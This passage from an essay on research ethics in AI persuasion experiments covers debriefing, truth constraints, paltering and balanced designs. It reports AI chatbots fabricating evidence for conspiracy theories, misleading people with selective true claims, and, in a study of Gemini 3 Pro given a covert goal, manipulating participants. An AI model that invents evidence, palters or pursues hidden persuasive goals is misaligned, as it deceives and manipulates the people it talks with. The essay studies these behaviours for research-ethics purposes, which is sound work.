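Neither article describes a debriefing that corrected these claims. Hackenburg and colleagues write in their main text only that participants "received a debrief". They started the experiments in December 2024 and the automated fact-checking in April 2025, which was too late to correct the earliest participants before they left. The main text of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* does not mention a debriefing. Correcting the claims made in each person's conversation would take something like the second chatbot that Costello and colleagues used.

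When an experiment changes people's political opinions as well as their factual beliefs, even a thorough correction of the facts leaves the question of what to do about the opinions. Suppose someone comes to support nuclear power after a conversation with 20 true claims and five false ones. The researchers can correct the five, but they cannot tell her that her new opinion is wrong, and if they argue her back to her old one they are taking a political side. They could reasonably tell her which claims were false, show her the best case for the other side and let her decide.

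The shift in opinion seems to fade. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. These figures are for opinions about policy, and nobody measured whether people still believed the false claims.

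### What a truth constraint changes

If false claims add little to persuasion, researchers could ban them with almost no effect on their results. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for that premise. One model was no more persuasive when they told it to use fabricated information than when they asked it for facts. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to test the idea properly.

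Costello and colleagues made a much larger change in their third conspiracy experiment, with 818 people. They used the same GPT-4o model as in Study 2 but no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". A claim counted as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 in the fact-check.

| | Study 2: allowed to lie | Study 3: truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
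| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguging against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Rise in belief after the case for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
| Fall in belief after the case against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

Limiting the chatbot to true or contested claims cut the false claims in its case for a theory from about three to fewer than one, out of about 12 relevant claims per conversation. The chatbot became much less persuasive when arguing for a theory, but little or no less persuasive when arguing against one. Hearing the case for a theory still increased belief in it, even though the fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories across the four studies as false and 2 per cent as true.

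The chatbot did not always do as the researchers asked. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average for the remaining conversations must therefore have been a rise of about 7.8 points:

*(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8*

Of the drop from 11.9 points to 4.55, roughly four points came from weaker arguments and roughly three from the chatbot failing to make the case at all. Researchers studying how persuasive accurate arguments for a false theory are should use the 7.8-point figure, while ethics committees assessing what happens to participants should use 4.55.

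Both figures are less secure than those from the other studies. Costello and colleagues recruited the samples for Studies 2 and 3 separately, and participants in Study 3 were on average about 11 years younger than those in Study 2. They did not preregister Study 3, and they call its results exploratory. The difference between 11.9 and 4.55 is too large to attribute to chance, but a trial that randomly assigned people to a constrained or an unconstrained chatbot would measure it better.

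### Misleading people with true statements

A persuader who misleads people with true statements is paltering. Suppose 100,000 people in their late seventies receive a vaccine, and 300 of them die within a month. If about 300 people in a group of that age and size die in any month, the figure is no reason to think the vaccine killed anyone. But a chatbot could lead listeners to believe the vaccine was deadly by truthfully saying that 300 people died within a month of vaccination.

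Costello and colleagues think this is how the constrained chatbot still raised belief, and other results from their experiments fit that explanation. In the quarter of Study 2 conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as in the study as a whole. This comparison was not randomised, and the chatbot may have been more accurate about theories that had more real evidence in their favour. But it suggests that a case for a conspiracy theory can persuade people without many outright falsehoods.

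Paltering is harder to debrief than lying. Researchers can fully correct an invented statistic by saying "We made this up." To correct the vaccine example, they have to confirm the 300 deaths and then explain what the chatbot left out. A participant who skims the explanation may remember only that the researchers confirmed the deaths.

The usual disclosure may also be inaccurate. Conversations in Study 3 averaged fewer than one false claim, so many of the people who had to affirm that they had probably been exposed to false claims may have heard none. After a truth-constrained conversation, it would be better to tell participants that the chatbot selected its facts to favour one side, and to list the most important facts it omitted.

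### Models with different limits

Researchers can also rely on the limits a developer has built into a model, but these vary greatly between models. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, then among the most advanced available, and allowed every model to invent evidence. The table covers participants assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy theory.

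| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

The researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for the theory, but it mostly argued against it, so participants who were meant to become more convinced became less convinced. This protected them better than the truth constraint did, but it also meant that the researchers could learn little from the experiment about how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it did argue for a conspiracy theory.

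Among the other three models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest persuasive effect, although its share of false claims was about half that of Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that false claims don't help persuade people. But a review board should not treat a low rate of false claims as evidence that a persuader will have little effect.

A developer can change these limits at any time, and Google upgraded the Gemini model during the study. Researchers who rely on a model's own safeguards need to check them again just before recruiting and monitor the early transcripts.

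### A hidden goal without invented facts

A truth constraint normally covers what the chatbot says about the subject, but may not cover what participants believe about the chatbot itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, finance or health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

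The researchers gave the model a covert goal of steering the participant towards one option. In one condition, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they let it choose its own tactics but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A control group read information cards instead of talking to a chatbot.

Instructing a chatbot not to deceive is hard to reconcile with giving it a covert goal. Someone who asks for help with a health question and gets only accurate statements may still assume that the chatbot is trying to help her decide, when it has been told which option to favour. The researchers' definition of manipulation allows for this, because it includes any influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and deception is only one form. They hold that manipulation does some harm even when it changes nobody's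 mind.

The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour in these experiments, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. The control group read cards that also favoured one option, so the comparison shows how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided reading. It probably understates the conversation's effect compared with no persuasion at all.

Akbulut and colleagues limited possible harm through their choice of task as well as their instructions. They write that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, and they settled for small stakes as an indicator of larger risks. The finance studies used a fictional fund, so misled participants could not later invest in it, but they could still leave with a worse understanding of how to judge a real fund.

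Their debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz, which is more than most studies provide. But participants gave their final opinion before the debriefing, so the study cannot show whether the debriefing reversed the change.

### Moving people only towards the better-supported view

Experiments on arguing people out of conspiracy theories avoid much of this trouble, because a participant who stays persuaded is usually better off. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports two of them, the one after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and another, with 1,042 people, after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, a chatbot's arguments reduced belief in the participant's own theory by about seven points more than a conversation about something unrelated did.

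The first experiment began three days after a man shot at Trump, when the public knew very little about him. The chatbot relied less on facts than chatbots had when arguing against older conspiracy theories, and more on arguments for withholding judgement. It lowered belief in conspiracies without detectably raising trust in the official explanation. That seems the right result when there is hardly any official explanation to trust. When there is little evidence, the better-supported view may be that nobody knows yet, and a chatbot that makes people certain of the official account has made them more confident than the evidence warrants.

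It would be convenient if these effects could stand in for the effects of falsehoods. If a chatbot can lower belief in a false theory by 12 points, perhaps it can raise it by 12 as well, and nobody needs to run the second experiment. In the first two studies by Costello and colleagues, the two averages were indeed close. The similarity did not extend much further:

- **Large changes.** In Study 1, the case against the theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, more than twice the share that the case for it moved that far.
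- **Sharing.** In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After the case against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After the case for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

Someone who assumed the effects were symmetrical would have greatly overestimated how much people shared conspiracy theories. For another outcome, such as a decision about a vaccine, the same assumption could just as easily lead to an underestimate.

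The participants in the assassination experiments also differed in that they already held a conspiratorial view, so the results concern giving up a belief rather than acquiring one.

### Who decides what is contested?

Restrictions on the conclusion or the direction require someone to judge the evidence before the study begins. This can be hard, as the origin of COVID-19 shows. In the enhanced debriefing by Clayton and colleagues, some participants affirmed that there was "no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab". Costello and colleagues list the laboratory-origin hypothesis among the conspiracy theories their participants discussed, alongside the claim that the Moon landings were a hoax.

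The debriefing is easiest to defend if "created" means engineered. According to Israel Hayom (2025), most US intelligence agencies have concluded that the virus was not genetically engineered, and all of them agree that it was not developed as a biological weapon. Health Policy Watch reports that an expert group convened by the World Health Organization found the idea of deliberate manipulation "largely unsupported".

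Official bodies disagree about whether the virus leaked by accident. In 2023, the year Clayton and colleagues ran these studies, the US Energy Department judged a leak the most likely origin, with low confidence, and the FBI director said his agency agreed (Fortune, 2025). In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. Its spokesperson said that research-related and natural origins both "remain plausible" (Spectrum News 13, 2025). In June 2025 the expert group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus spread from animals, but the WHO director-general said that all hypotheses, including a leak, must still be considered.

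The US government's public position has since hardened. In *Press Releases 2026* (2026), ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, says research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology is "widely viewed" as the source of an unintentional leak. The office also released a report that, according to The Washington Times (2026), describes conditions at the institute in 2019, including genetic modification of bat coronaviruses and accidents with coronavirus materials. But South Asian Herald notes that the agencies have not issued a new joint conclusion.

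On this evidence, a laboratory accident is a reasonably contested claim, and deliberate engineering is much less well supported. A debriefing could say so:

> Most US intelligence agencies have concluded that the virus was not genetically engineered. Experts and official bodies disagree about whether it reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident.

This is less satisfying than "no evidence", but it will not need retracting if the evidence for an accident improves. It also does not give participants who read the news a good reason to distrust the rest of the debriefing.

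Researchers should treat a claim as contested if people who know the evidence and have no strong stake in the answer still disagree about it. They can't rely on officials alone to decide this, because different offices disagree and a change of government can change an office's position. One dissenter with a relevant degree isn't enough either, because anyone who wants to make a settled question look open can usually find such a person.

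Researchers could write down the exact claim, ask several specialists with different views to classify it, and publish their dated answers. If the specialists disagree, the researchers should treat the claim as contested. They should also split a broad claim into parts, such as "created" and "leaked" here, and repeat the check before the debriefing if months have passed.

### Arguing both sides

On a contested question, researchers can assign half of the participants to a persuader who argues for a policy and half to one who argues against it. If *p* is the share who hear the case for it, which raises support by *a* points, and the case against lowers support by *b* points, the average shift is:

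*average shift = p × a − (1 − p) × b*

If a study moves two equal groups 10 points in opposite directions, the average opinion across all participants does not change, even though the typical participant has moved 10 points.

This design also needs fewer people. As with the paired versions of the Tessovay facts, comparing two opposed groups doubles the difference, here to 20 points, and detecting an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many participants. However, the same 20 points could come from one very persuasive case and one useless one, and then the average shift would not be zero. To tell which happened, researchers need a third group that hears neither case, or good measurements of people's starting opinions.

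Hackenburg and colleagues balanced liberal and conservative positions across their issues, which limits any overall push to the left or right. In the other political persuasion study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Everyone who talked with a persuader about a given issue heard the case for the same side, so any lasting effect on that issue would have accumulated in one direction.

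Whether it helps to push participants in opposite directions, so that the average opinion stays the same, depends on what they do with their opinions. Before a referendum, two such participants may cast votes that offset each other, although each might have voted differently without the study. Personal decisions do not offset each other in this way. If a chatbot persuades one participant to skip a vaccination and another to get one, the second participant's vaccination does not make the first any safer.

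The design makes even less sense when one side is plainly false. In Study 2 of the conspiracy experiments, the rise in one group and the fall in the other would almost cancel out in an average of two equal groups. But each person who became more convinced of a false theory still needed a correction, because the other group's more accurate beliefs did not help them.

### Questions the restrictions leave open

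If a persuader follows all three restrictions, it argues with accurate statements for a conclusion that the evidence supports. Participants may still misunderstand something, but the study no longer sets out to create a false belief. It therefore cannot answer several of the questions that led researchers to plant false beliefs in the first place:

- How much does fabricated evidence add to what a persuader can achieve with true but selective evidence?
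- Which false claims about real subjects do people accept, and how far does this depend on their politics or earlier beliefs?
- How long does a false belief last after a conversation with an AI system, and does it change what people do?
- How much of it remains after a debriefing?

Researchers can answer some of the questions on this list by relaxing one restriction at a time. They can study paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, by having a chatbot argue for a false conclusion using only true claims. Participants then need a correction as much as if the chatbot had lied. Researchers can use contested topics to study how persuasion works when people care about the subject, and whether people notice inaccurate claims, provided that they check the transcripts and correct any inaccuracies they find. They can use invented facts, about which nobody has a prior opinion, to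 measure how long a planted belief lasts and how well a debriefing removes it.

None of these can show how much a particular lie about a vaccine or an election changes the beliefs of people who already have views on the subject, or whether a debriefing undoes the change. To measure that, researchers have to tell some of those people the lie.
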